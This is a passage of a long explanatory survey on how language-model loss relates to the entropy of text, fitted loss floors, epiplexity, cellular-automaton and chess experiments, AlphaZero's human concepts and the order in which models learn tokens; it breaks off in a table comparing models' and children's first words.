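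The new fit is more credible because it implies that a developer should use about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues chose for Chinchilla. The original fit implies about 70, which conflicts with that choice and with their other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the advice on balancing model size and data holds up well. That finding is only weak evidence that the estimated loss floor is right, because adding a constant to every loss does not change which balance gives the lowest loss.

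Even the new fit leaves considerable uncertainty. If we keep Chinchilla's predicted loss the same, the reducible share falls to 5% when we raise the fit's floor by two standard errors and rises to 11% when we lower it by the same amount.

This 8% share adds up to 15.7 nats over a passage of 100 tokens, at 0.157 nats per token. A predictor at the fitted floor would typically assign such a passage about six million times the probability that Chinchilla did.

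### Why the fitted floor moves

The floor is an extrapolation far beyond any network yet trained, and quite different floors can fit the same losses. Suppose the largest network in a series is 100 times the size of the smallest, and the networks' losses follow the curve $1.7 + x^{-0.3}$, where $x$ is a network's size relative to the smallest. The curve $1.6 + 1.09\,x^{-0.252}$ stays within about 0.01 of the first over that range, and Besiroglu and colleagues could not read losses off the chart more precisely than that. Yet the largest network has 0.25 nats left to remove under the first curve and 0.34 under the second.

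The shape of the curve is also an assumption. *Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula, which adds separate terms for size and data, with one in which the two interact. Both fitted one large collection of training runs very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.995 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.998 for the other. But Chinchilla's formula had about three times the other's error in predicting the losses of larger networks, and about twice its error in predicting the effect of more data. On the farthest extrapolations, the two were about equally inaccurate, and estimating $E$ requires extrapolating even farther. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that differences in the formula, training setup, evaluation and fitting method can all lead to different conclusions.

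Even a perfect fit would give a number that depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one tokenizer's tokens are a quarter longer than another's, the loss per token and its floor are both a quarter higher, even if the network predicts the text as a whole equally well. Reporting bits per character or per byte avoids this. The number also depends on the text, since a list of postcodes is harder to predict than a contract made of standard clauses.

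Context length matters too. If a longer context would help, the fitted $E$ includes loss that a network with a larger window could remove.

### Text that stays informative for pages

Scheibner and colleagues replayed Shannon's game with language models in place of people. They used OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model of their own, and computed the loss from the probability each model gave to the actual next token. They converted everything to characters so they could compare models with different tokenizers.

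On web pages, the models' losses at 100 characters of context were within Shannon's bounds. The losses kept falling slowly up to the longest contexts tested, about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. The decline was much slower than Hilberg had inferred from the early data, but it counts against Shannon's idea that 100 characters of context are about enough.

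The loss on poetry was higher and seemed to level off within the range tested, while the loss on Wikipedia articles kept falling. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether poems contain fewer long-range regularities or the models saw too little poetry to learn them.

About half of the decline came from tokens that became almost certain once enough of the text was available. The rest came from the other tokens gradually becoming less uncertain. For example, a character's surname might be nearly certain by the tenth page because it has appeared often. A better sense of the author's style makes many other words slightly easier to predict.

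Long-range structure can also be detected without a model. Scheibner and colleagues measured how much knowing one character helps predict another a given distance away. On the web pages, this mutual information fell roughly as the distance to the power −0.12, so a tenfold increase in distance reduced it by only about a quarter. It was tiny at long distances but remained measurable over thousands of characters.

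Such correlations could arise because distant words depend on each other directly, as when a witness repeats an earlier statement. They could also come from a latent variable, such as the topic, that influences every part of the text and that a reader can infer more accurately after seeing more of it. Scheibner and colleagues point out that, under the second explanation, the remaining entropy of web pages would have to be less than half a bit per character for a reader who knew the variable from the start.

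A falling loss also doesn't quite prove that the entropy falls, because an imperfect network may use early pages to learn things that a perfect predictor would already know, such as the spelling patterns of Welsh place names. The models' calibration doesn't settle this either. For three of the four, the average uncertainty in their predictions closely matched their average loss at long contexts, which would be true of a perfect predictor but also of one that knew only how often each letter occurs.

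In the model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, loss at short contexts quickly came close to its final value, while loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. This agrees with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, and it held for contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, much longer than those Cagnetta and colleagues measured. Scheibner and colleagues did not test the theory's exponents, so their result supports the prediction that loss levels off at short contexts first, but not the predicted rate.

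### A theory of the one-bit figure

Shannon measured the entropy of English at about one bit per character but had no theory of why it should have that value. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) propose a theory in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. They treat a text as a tree in which the whole divides into a few passages that each make a point, those passages divide into smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. They had a language model divide 925 Reddit stories this way, then compared the resulting trees with random ones.

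A random tree depends on a single number, $K$, the largest number of pieces into which a chunk can split. To split a chunk of $n$ tokens, one places $K-1$ dividers at random before, between or after the tokens, and some pieces may be empty. The number of possible splits is

$$Z_K(n) = \binom{n+K-1}{K-1}.$$

With $K = 4$, a chunk of 10 tokens can split in 286 ways, and specifying one takes $\ln 286$, or about 5.7 nats. The same process then splits each piece. Adding up the nats for all the splits in a large tree gives an entropy per token that depends only on $K$.

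For $K = 4$, this entropy is about 2.5 nats per token. On the Reddit stories, the open model Llama 3.3 70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token, or about 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested $K = 4$ for narrative text because people can hold about four items in working memory, and $K = 4$ also best matched the sizes of the chunks in the stories. The best value of $K$ was 2 or 3 for children's stories and 6 for modern poetry, and the losses of language models showed a similar trend.

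If the theory is right, the hierarchy of points by which people organise a text accounts for much of its entropy, which would connect the floor directly to human-scale structure. But a tree records only where a text divides, and two stories with different characters and events can divide in the same places. If trees accounted for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats, knowing where a text divides would leave almost no uncertainty about its words, which is hard to believe. Real trees are probably much more regular than random ones, even if their chunks have similar sizes, so the close match between the two numbers is probably partly a coincidence.

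Much of the entropy in the random trees also comes from very small chunks. The theory already gives 1.8 nats per token for a five-token phrase. Divisions at that scale reflect grammar more than the points a story makes. Zhong and colleagues claim only that the hierarchy could make an important, or even dominant, contribution to the total.

### Losses at the frontier

Leading developers rarely publish their models' losses. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They are cross-entropy losses (also called log-perplexities) on a fixed sample of internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

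If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the uncertainty fell from an even choice among 2.7 tokens to one among 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, or a choice among about 2.0 tokens. These low figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because code and general text have different lowest achievable losses.

Most of the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports two reservations about the curve. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o,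 and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. The test sample is small, so part of the curve's shape could be an artefact of the measurement.

Microsoft later tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, so neither problem affects that comparison. Microsoft suggests that developers with different tokenizers compare bits per byte, but they would also need the same test data.

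Pachocki says the floor for this code is unknown, which makes it difficult to judge how much of the reducible loss is gone. If the floor were 0.3, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed a third of GPT-3.5's reducible loss. If it were 0.6, the same fall would have removed nearly 60%. A further fall to 0.69 would remove 15% of the remaining reducible loss with a floor of 0.3 and 44% with a floor of 0.6.

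Pachocki expects that as the loss nears its floor, smaller reductions in loss will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. The smaller reductions fit the scaling laws. If the reducible loss follows a power law, each doubling of resources removes the same fraction of it, so the absolute reductions shrink as the loss approaches the floor. The scaling laws do not imply that a given reduction in loss always produces the same increase in ability, let alone a larger one near the floor. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, remarks that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance.

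According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. At least 26% of GPT-3.5's loss on this code was therefore reducible, since a later model has removed that much, and the reducible part could have been far larger.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic and co-author of the data-manifold theory of scaling, replied the following month with the corresponding curve for Anthropic's models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that the curve falls 28%, from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.225 for an internal model in November 2026. OpenAI's curve fell by a similar proportion. But each company uses its own data and units, so Anthropic's lower numbers do not mean that its models predict better.

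Kaplan also compared loss with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and use Anthropic's internal version of the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

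The main reason is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers to problems such as those in science or programming. Developers measure the pretraining loss before this stage, so it cannot reflect anything the model learns during it. Pachocki similarly says that writing out a chain of thought greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its perplexity. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

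These comparisons also show a limit on what we can learn about a model's concepts from its loss. Reinforcement learning might mostly teach a model to make better use of abstractions it acquired while learning to predict text. In that case, GPT-4o and o3 could have very similar concepts despite their different scores. Reinforcement learning might instead create new abstractions, such as ones for planning a long proof. The pretraining loss would be the same in both cases.

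### Breaking down an improvement

A model's loss is an upper bound on how much loss can still be removed, and subtracting a fitted floor from it estimates how much actually can be. We can't tell from either number what kind of structure the model has yet to learn. A fall of 0.05 nats per token could come from remembering more people's names or from learning a regularity that no one has noticed. Some of the remaining structure may also take too much computation to extract, a limit that time-bounded entropy is meant to account for.

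To find out, researchers could divide up the gain from one model to the next. For each token $x_i$ and its context $c_i$, the gain is

$$g_i = \log q_{\text{new}}(x_i \mid c_i) - \log q_{\text{old}}(x_i \mid c_i).$$

The average of $g_i$ over a text equals the fall in loss, so the gains on different groups of tokens add up to the total. Two models with the same tokenizer are enough to measure these gains, even if the floor is unknown.

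Sorting tokens by gain would show whether the improvement is concentrated in a few of them. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, an average gain of 0.05 nats comes to 500 nats. Half of that could come from 50 tokens on which the new model gained 5 nats each, perhaps because it had learned an obscure fact. Or the whole gain could consist of tiny improvements everywhere, perhaps because the model had learned more about style. A gain on one token can be luck, since a model may give a word more probability for a bad reason. Researchers would therefore have to average over many similar tokens.

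The effect of context length is fairly easy to test by giving both models only the last 100 tokens. If most of the new model's advantage disappears, it depended on earlier text. Scheibner and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing losses at different context lengths during training. Repeating the comparison on consecutive frontier models would show whether recent gains came from using more distant text or from using nearby words better.

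Concepts are the hardest part to measure. Researchers could label a text with as many human-scale abstractions as possible, including specialist ones, and train a small predictor on the old model's internal activity, then add the labels to its input and measure how much its predictions improve. If the labels cut the new model's advantage over this predictor from 0.05 to 0.01 nats per token, named concepts would be enough to recover most of that advantage, though the new model might have gained it in another way.

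The last 0.01 would be a good place to look for finer latent structure, though some of it might come from things the annotators missed or from the new model combining familiar concepts better. Researchers also couldn't always credit a gain to a single concept. If two concepts predict a word only in combination, like the two random bits that determine a third, whichever one the researchers add last gets all the credit. They would have to add the concepts in several different orders and report how much each one's share changed.

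## Experiments on data whose hidden rules are known

Nobody has a complete list of the regularities in real text, so researchers can't check which ones a language model has missed. When they generate artificial data, they choose the underlying rule and can test whether a network finds it or relies on a coarser description. Chess is an intermediate case because its rules are simple and fully known, but nobody knows how to play it perfectly, and people have spent centuries naming its important patterns.

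### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, replace the perfect predictor with one that has a limited computing time $T$. Let $X$ be a whole dataset. Among all programs $P$ that can assign it a probability within time $T$, they pick the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help. If $P^*$ is the best program, then

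$$S_T(X) = |P^*| \quad\text{and}\quad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

$S_T$ is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with time $T$ can extract. $H_T$ is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer.

Suppose three programs can describe a dataset of a million bits:

| Program | Length in bits | Bits to record the data | Running time |
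|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | One second |
| Uses a catalogue of common patterns | 50,000 | 700,000 | One hour |
| Applies the exact rule | 200 | 0 | One century |

For an observer with a day to compute, the best description is the catalogue, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 700,000 bits. For an observer with a century, the epiplexity is 200 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 0. The catalogue is a coarser description and a longer program, but it runs faster.

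Limited computation can also make data look purely random. A pseudorandom number generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. The string's ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any reasonably fast observer, the string's time-bounded entropy is nearly its full length and its epiplexity is close to zero.

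Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area under the loss curve above its final value,

$$S \approx \sum_{i=1}^{M} (L_i - L_M),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th training token when the network first meets it and $L_M$ is the final loss. If a network's loss averages 4, 3, 2.5 and 2 bits over four successive million tokens, and 2 is the final value, the area is 3.5 million bits. The curve stays flat for random data and drops at once for trivial data, so both give a small area. A large area requires a long, substantial decline.

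Finzi and colleagues call this estimate heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another. For most of their experiments, they used a slower and more rigorous method, which trains one network on samples from another and adds up the differences between their predictions. The heuristic estimate was usually several times larger, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly.

### An exact rule and its shortcuts

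An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. Under rule 54, a cell flips if at least one neighbour is 1 and otherwise stays the same. A lone 1 therefore becomes 111 and then 10001. From less regular starting rows, the rule produces patterns called gliders, which travel along the row and change when they collide.

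Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's previous value, so after 48 steps the row has only shifted, and the networks learned this almost at once. Rule 30 gives each cell its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. The networks made no progress on this rule. On rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as computation increased, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so the length of the true rule is a poor guide to how much a limited network has to learn.

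In another experiment with rule 54, the networks had to predict 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly. Others, which Finzi and colleagues call looped, first wrote out intermediate rows, up to one for every four steps. A small direct network can't perform enough computation in one pass to apply the exact rule 64 times, so it has to rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a glider and predicting its position.

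At first, more computation lowered the direct networks' total description length and raised their epiplexity, as if they were learning more kinds of glider and more collisions. Looped networks did worse at this stage. Past a certain amount of computation, a looped network suddenly gave the shortest description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think this network had probably learned the exact rule and was applying it repeatedly. Networks that wrote out only two, four or eight rows never had an advantage.

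This evidence comes from loss curves and description lengths. Finzi and colleagues did not look for gliders inside the networks, so both the catalogue and the exact rule are inferences. They compared separate networks at each level of computation, and the one with the shortest description changed from a direct network to a looped one. No single network learned gliders and then discarded them. The looped networks also had an extra advantage because their training data included the intermediate rows.

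Even so, the result complicates the argument that limited systems tend to learn summaries. In Wentworth's forest, a summary in terms of trees tracks far fewer variables than a molecular simulation. But the laws governing the molecules are much shorter than a useful account of how trees grow, fall and burn. A network short of computing time may therefore need to store more knowledge than one that can run the exact laws. If the network became able to run those laws, it could lose the summary, since a program that only applies rule 54 has no variable for a glider.

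Finzi and colleagues expect such switches to be uncommon in natural data. The exact process behind a natural dataset might be basic physics, which no real observer could simulate in enough detail. With any realistic amount of computation, they expect networks to find more structure as computation grows, as the direct networks did before the switch.

### Hidden bits and missing rows

Finzi and colleagues hid part of the input to study the kind of inference that a detective novel requires of its reader. They applied rule 30 for four steps to a random row of 32 cells, removed the first $h$ cells of the starting row, with $h$ ranging from 0 to 5, and trained networks to predict the final row from the remaining cells.

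With $h$ cells hidden, there are $2^h$ equally likely starting rows, so the best possible loss on the whole final row is $h$ bits. One way to reach this loss is to apply the rule to every candidate starting row and rule out those that conflict with each cell of the final row as it appears. There are 8 candidates with three hidden cells and 32 with five.

The networks reached the best possible loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with $h$. We would expect this if they were testing every candidate, although Finzi and colleagues did not confirm that they were. Epiplexity also increased with $h$. The program that generated the data did no inference, so the networks had learned a procedure that the program did not contain.

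At the same rate of growth, 50 hidden cells would mean about a quadrillion candidates. The best possible loss would be only 50 bits, but no network could get close to it by this method. So a finite network can miss structure that its data fully determine, even if it has learned the rule. Rule 30 appears to have no gliders or other easy shortcuts, so there is no good coarse description to use in the meantime.

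Other hidden quantities take much less computation to infer. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from Markov chains, in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before it. A chain with eight symbols can be described by a table with eight rows, each giving the probabilities of what follows one symbol. Every sequence had its own table. The network received the table with $h$ rows missing, followed by the sequence.

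When a symbol's row is present, the network can read off the right probabilities for the next symbol. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from what followed that symbol earlier in the sequence. A symbol appears about 64 times in 512 positions on average, so these estimates can become quite good.

The networks first learned to use the given rows. For a while, their loss matched that of a strategy that uses these rows and, where a row is missing, predicts from how common each symbol is overall. Later, their loss reached the theoretical value for using the given rows and inferring the rest. Epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when all or none were, because only a network given some of the rows needed both methods.

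The Markov chain experiment gives the best evidence of learning order among these experiments because it follows the same networks over time. The networks first learned to use the information they were given, then relied on a crude average for what was missing, and later learned to infer it. The harder parts also came later in the sparse parity tasks and the random hierarchy model. But the given and missing rows of the transition matrix describe the same kind of thing, so the difference in timing comes from how hard they are to use, not from whether people have a name for them.

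A similar delay appeared when Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of human chess games. One version listed the moves and then the final position. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to work out how the game could have reached it. The position-first version had higher loss and epiplexity. But with little computation, the two versions gave nearly the same results, probably because small networks learned only surface statistics common to both.

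Finzi and colleagues then trained both kinds of network further on two new tasks. The two kinds solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the networks trained on the position-first version were better at judging which side was ahead. These networks had learned more useful structure despite their higher loss, so loss is a poor guide to how much structure networks have learned when their data are ordered differently.

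### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Chess also has a short exact solution. A program can follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the best move, but this takes too long to be useful. DeepMind's AlphaZero instead uses a neural network with tens of millions of parameters. For each position, the network gives a probability to every move and estimates the result of the game. A tree search then uses these outputs to look ahead. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, and with the search it plays better than any person.

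AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so any human concepts in its network must have come from the game itself, whereas a language model could get them from human text. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in checkpoints from a million training steps. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written scores for things such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They added 116 that were more specific, such as whether a piece is pinned. For each concept, layer and checkpoint, they trained a linear probe to predict the concept's value from the network's internal activity.

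Many concepts began to get much easier to decode at around 32,000 steps, about 3% of the way through training. Stockfish's overall score was almost impossible to decode early on, but decoding began to improve substantially after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe on the middle layers could predict the score with an $R^2$ above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results.

McGrath and colleagues tested when the network began to use the concepts by predicting its estimate of the game's result from a weighted sum of concept values. Material, the total value of the pieces, began to contribute to the prediction at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at about 32,000, and space, the amount of the board a player controls, came late. The weights of the individual pieces settled close to the values in beginners' books by 128,000 steps. The network began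 to favour standard opening moves between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between checkpoints before seeing these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it valued material better, and that the next improvement, up to 64,000 steps, came mainly from king safety. This order roughly matches the one from the probes.

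Some details differed between training runs. After the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two gave nearly as much to another. The two replies are considered about equally good in opening theory. The broad concepts appeared in the same way in both runs that McGrath and colleagues probed, but the choice of reply, which made little difference to winning, seems to have depended on chance.

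AlphaZero's progress also differed from the history of human chess. It started with no preference among moves, and uncertainty about its first move fell from 4.3 bits to about 3 during training. The earliest recorded human players nearly always moved the king's pawn, and the same measure for strong players rose from about 0.3 bits before 1800 to about 1.9 at the end of the twentieth century.

These results support the natural abstraction hypothesis in one respect, since people and AlphaZero learned many of the same concepts from very different starting points. They don't show that human concepts came first, because McGrath and colleagues could only track when AlphaZero learned the human concepts on their list. It might have learned unnamed patterns just as early. The order also fits the idea that networks learn the strongest regularities first, since material helps predict the result in very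 many positions.

A probe can mislead by picking up something that only correlates with a concept, or it can fail because the concept's formula is poor. McGrath and colleagues examined the 12 positions where their prediction of Stockfish's score most overestimated White's advantage, and in all of them White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's network has to account for such captures, while Stockfish handles them through search.

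Some human concepts, many of them about pawns, never became decodable. Others, such as threats, were easier to decode from early layers than from later ones. The network may use a concept in an intermediate calculation and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Olah's curve predicts that a network's match with human concepts falls as training makes it very capable. For most of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues describe, the match rose and then levelled off. Stockfish's measure of material imbalance is an exception, since it became harder to decode from the later layers after about 100,000 steps. Olah expects this kind of fall, but the measure is one engine's formula, and AlphaZero may simply value unusual combinations of pieces differently.

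### Concepts missing from human games

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that a list of human concepts would miss. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's activity that scores positions along the preferred line higher than those along a worse one, while involving as few units as possible. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept, and nobody had to say in advance what it meant.

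Most of these candidate concepts could be accidents of a single position, so Schut and colleagues tested whether each one could be taught. They took an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint that did not yet seem to have the concept and trained it on example positions paired with the final network's moves. If the concept was real, the checkpoint should then choose better moves in new positions that involved it. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

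They then kept a concept only if the main directions in the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 18 in every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters took part in the final test. They first solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for three players and 16 for the other:

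| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 42% | 5 |
| B | 33% | 58% | 3 |
| C | 25% | 42% | 2 |
| D | 38% | 44% | 1 |

Together they went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one solved only one more puzzle than before, and the puzzles before and after could have differed in difficulty. Since all four studied the concepts, we can't tell from the results whether they learned the concepts or got used to AlphaZero's style.

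This is nonetheless some of the best evidence that a trained network can represent useful structure that experts lack. At first, some of the world's strongest players disagreed with AlphaZero on about three quarters of the puzzles. However, the evidence that the concepts were new is indirect, because a concept can be rare in human games when players understand it but find it too risky or too hard to calculate. Schut and colleagues also found links between the new concepts and ones that people had already labelled, so some may be unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas.

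The grandmasters' improvement fits Hubinger's suspicion that people with help could understand concepts that look alien at first. But the filtering made this outcome more likely, because Schut and colleagues removed 97.6% of the patterns, including any too intricate to teach from examples even to an earlier version of the same network. We therefore know that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar structure, but we know almost nothing about how much of it is beyond them.

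The teaching test also hints at when the concepts were learned. An earlier checkpoint lacked the surviving concepts and the final network had them, so AlphaZero must have learned them, or learned to act on them, fairly late. Many human concepts were decodable by 64,000 steps. This is consistent with human concepts coming first, but Schut and colleagues chose the earlier checkpoint because it did badly on positions that involve the surviving concepts, so any unfamiliar patterns it had already mastered would not have passed the test.

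In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that a different network's later layers drift towards alien representations. The network is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, their best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% (chance) and 65%.

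The fall in accuracy is clear, but it has more ordinary explanations. Early layers are close to the board, from which a probe can work out many concepts directly. The last layers only have to produce a move and can drop information that is no longer needed, as McGrath and colleagues suggest for threats in AlphaZero. The fall is also from layer to layer within one network, whereas Olah predicts a fall between weaker and stronger networks.

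Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces start in a random arrangement. Probes trained on ordinary chess were 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate there, depending on the concept and the type of probe. The researchers interpret this drop as a sign that the network had memorised patterns instead of learning general concepts. The probes could be partly responsible for the drop, since they were also trained on ordinary positions.

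### What carries over to text

Text offers many shortcuts, as rule 54 does, but unlike rule 54 it has no exact rule that a larger network could plausibly run, because that would mean simulating the writers and much of the world around them. If Finzi and colleagues are right about natural data, language models will keep learning more patterns as they grow, without suddenly switching to a short, exact rule.

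Finzi and colleagues used the same amount of computation to estimate the epiplexity of web text, chess records and small images. It was highest for text and lowest for images, where over 99% of the information was effectively random for the networks. They also derived a formula for epiplexity from the scaling law. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and unlimited computation, the formula gives about 11 gigabytes of structure for a trillion tokens of text, or about 3% of the total information. This estimate uses the area under the loss curve, so the true figure may be several times smaller.

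Neither the loss nor epiplexity measures how much of this structure people already have concepts for. Experiments on automata can't settle this for text, because human concepts play no part in producing an automaton's data. A glider is a useful summary for an observer, but the rule updates each cell without reference to gliders. People, however, use their concepts when they write. Someone being sarcastic chooses words with sarcasm in mind, so a network that infers the sarcasm has recovered part of what produced the text. This is a reason to expect human-scale abstractions to help more in predicting text than in predicting an automaton.

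AlphaZero shows that some human concepts are useful even when no human produced the data. This is some evidence that networks might also learn concepts that describe the world, such as "tree" or "heavy", which many kinds of learner might need. It is much weaker evidence for concepts such as "polite" or "unfair", which may help to predict text mainly because people think in those terms. Chess is also a favourable test for human concepts, because people developed chess concepts in order to win and AlphaZero was trained to win.

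The same difference in goals affects what a network learns beyond human level. A chess game has a winner whatever people believe, so AlphaZero gained by finding moves that human players undervalue. A language model lowers its loss by predicting what people write, including their mistakes. If most chess books overrate an attack, a good predictor of chess books has to reproduce that error. It might also learn that the attack fails, for instance from game records. But predicting text most directly rewards learning finer structure about the writers, such as small habits of phrasing that reveal where they grew up.

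Some text on web pages doesn't depend on human concepts in this way, such as genome sequences, share prices, server logs and chess games between computers. Learning from this text is more like the automaton experiments, and the most useful patterns may be ones that nobody has named.

Human-scale variables can also take a lot of computation to infer, like the hidden cells under rule 30. A letter between two old friends may depend on a quarrel that neither mentions. "Quarrel" is an ordinary concept, but working out who quarrelled, about what and who was to blame could mean comparing a huge number of possible histories with a few ambiguous sentences. A language model could have the concept from early in training and still be unable to apply it to the letter, so part of its remaining loss may come from familiar things that take too much computation to infer.

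## What language models acquire at each stage of training

Early in training, language models write almost nothing except the most common words. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models of 124 million parameters on English web text and saved 222 checkpoints of each. After 100 updates, 99.8% of the tokens the models wrote were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 updates, 86.5% of their continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 updates, they could finish a sentence sensibly, continuing "This is" with "a great way to make a difference in your life". After a million updates, they continued the same two words with an advertisement for a home in North Vancouver.

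The researchers compared each checkpoint with tables of token counts, ranging from a unigram table, which has only overall frequencies, to a 5-gram table, which uses the previous four tokens. They calculated each token's surprisal, the loss on that token alone, under the model and under each table. The models came closest to the unigram table at about 1,000 updates, and then to the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram tables in that order. After that, the models improved mostly on rare combinations of words, which take more context to predict. Belrose and colleagues saw the start of the same sequence in the Pythia models, as the distributional simplicity bias predicts.

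Language models first learn how often each token occurs. These frequencies are hard to class as a human concept, because readers know roughly that "the" is common but nobody knows the frequencies of 50,000 tokens. They aren't latent structure either, since anyone with a computer can count the tokens.

Chang and colleagues also measured when the models learned each of a million tokens in context. They counted a token as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance level to its lowest value. The token's overall frequency explained 76% of the variation in learning time, on a logarithmic scale. Adding five more predictors, including the token's probability given the previous four, raised this only to 78%. Part of speech, the only grammatical category among them, contributed 1.4 percentage points.

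Much of this apparently strong support for the view that frequency sets the order follows from the definition. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, chance level was 14.9 bits, and one model's surprisal for the word "for" eventually fell to 4.4 bits. The halfway mark was therefore about 9.7 bits, or a probability of one in 800. "For" makes up nearly 1% of English text, so a model that had learned only word frequencies, and nothing about where "for" belongs in a sentence, would pass the test.

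How well a model predicts a token by the end of training depends much less on frequency, which explains 27% of the variation in final surprisal. The previous four tokens explain another 33 percentage points, and all six predictors together leave 39% unexplained. Some of that 39% is the unpredictability of text, but it would also include any effect of meaning that depends on more than a few words, whether or not that meaning has a name.

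The order is similar across training runs. Many tokens suddenly became easier or harder to predict partway through training, at similar points in all five runs, although each run started from different random weights and shuffled the text differently. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Since the timing doesn't depend on which examples the model has just seen, Chang and colleagues infer that some abilities can be learned only after others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found the same kind of dependency in their composite task on sixteen bits.

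### The words children learn first

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, compared the order with that of children. They used 611 words from a checklist on which parents record what their child says. They then trained four models, two transformers and two LSTMs (an older recurrent design), on books and Wikipedia articles, and measured the average surprisal of each word at about 200 points in training. These are some of the words at either end of the order:

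| | Among the first | Among the last |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | a, and, for, he, of, the, was | bee, crayon, giraffe, pancake, yum, zebra |
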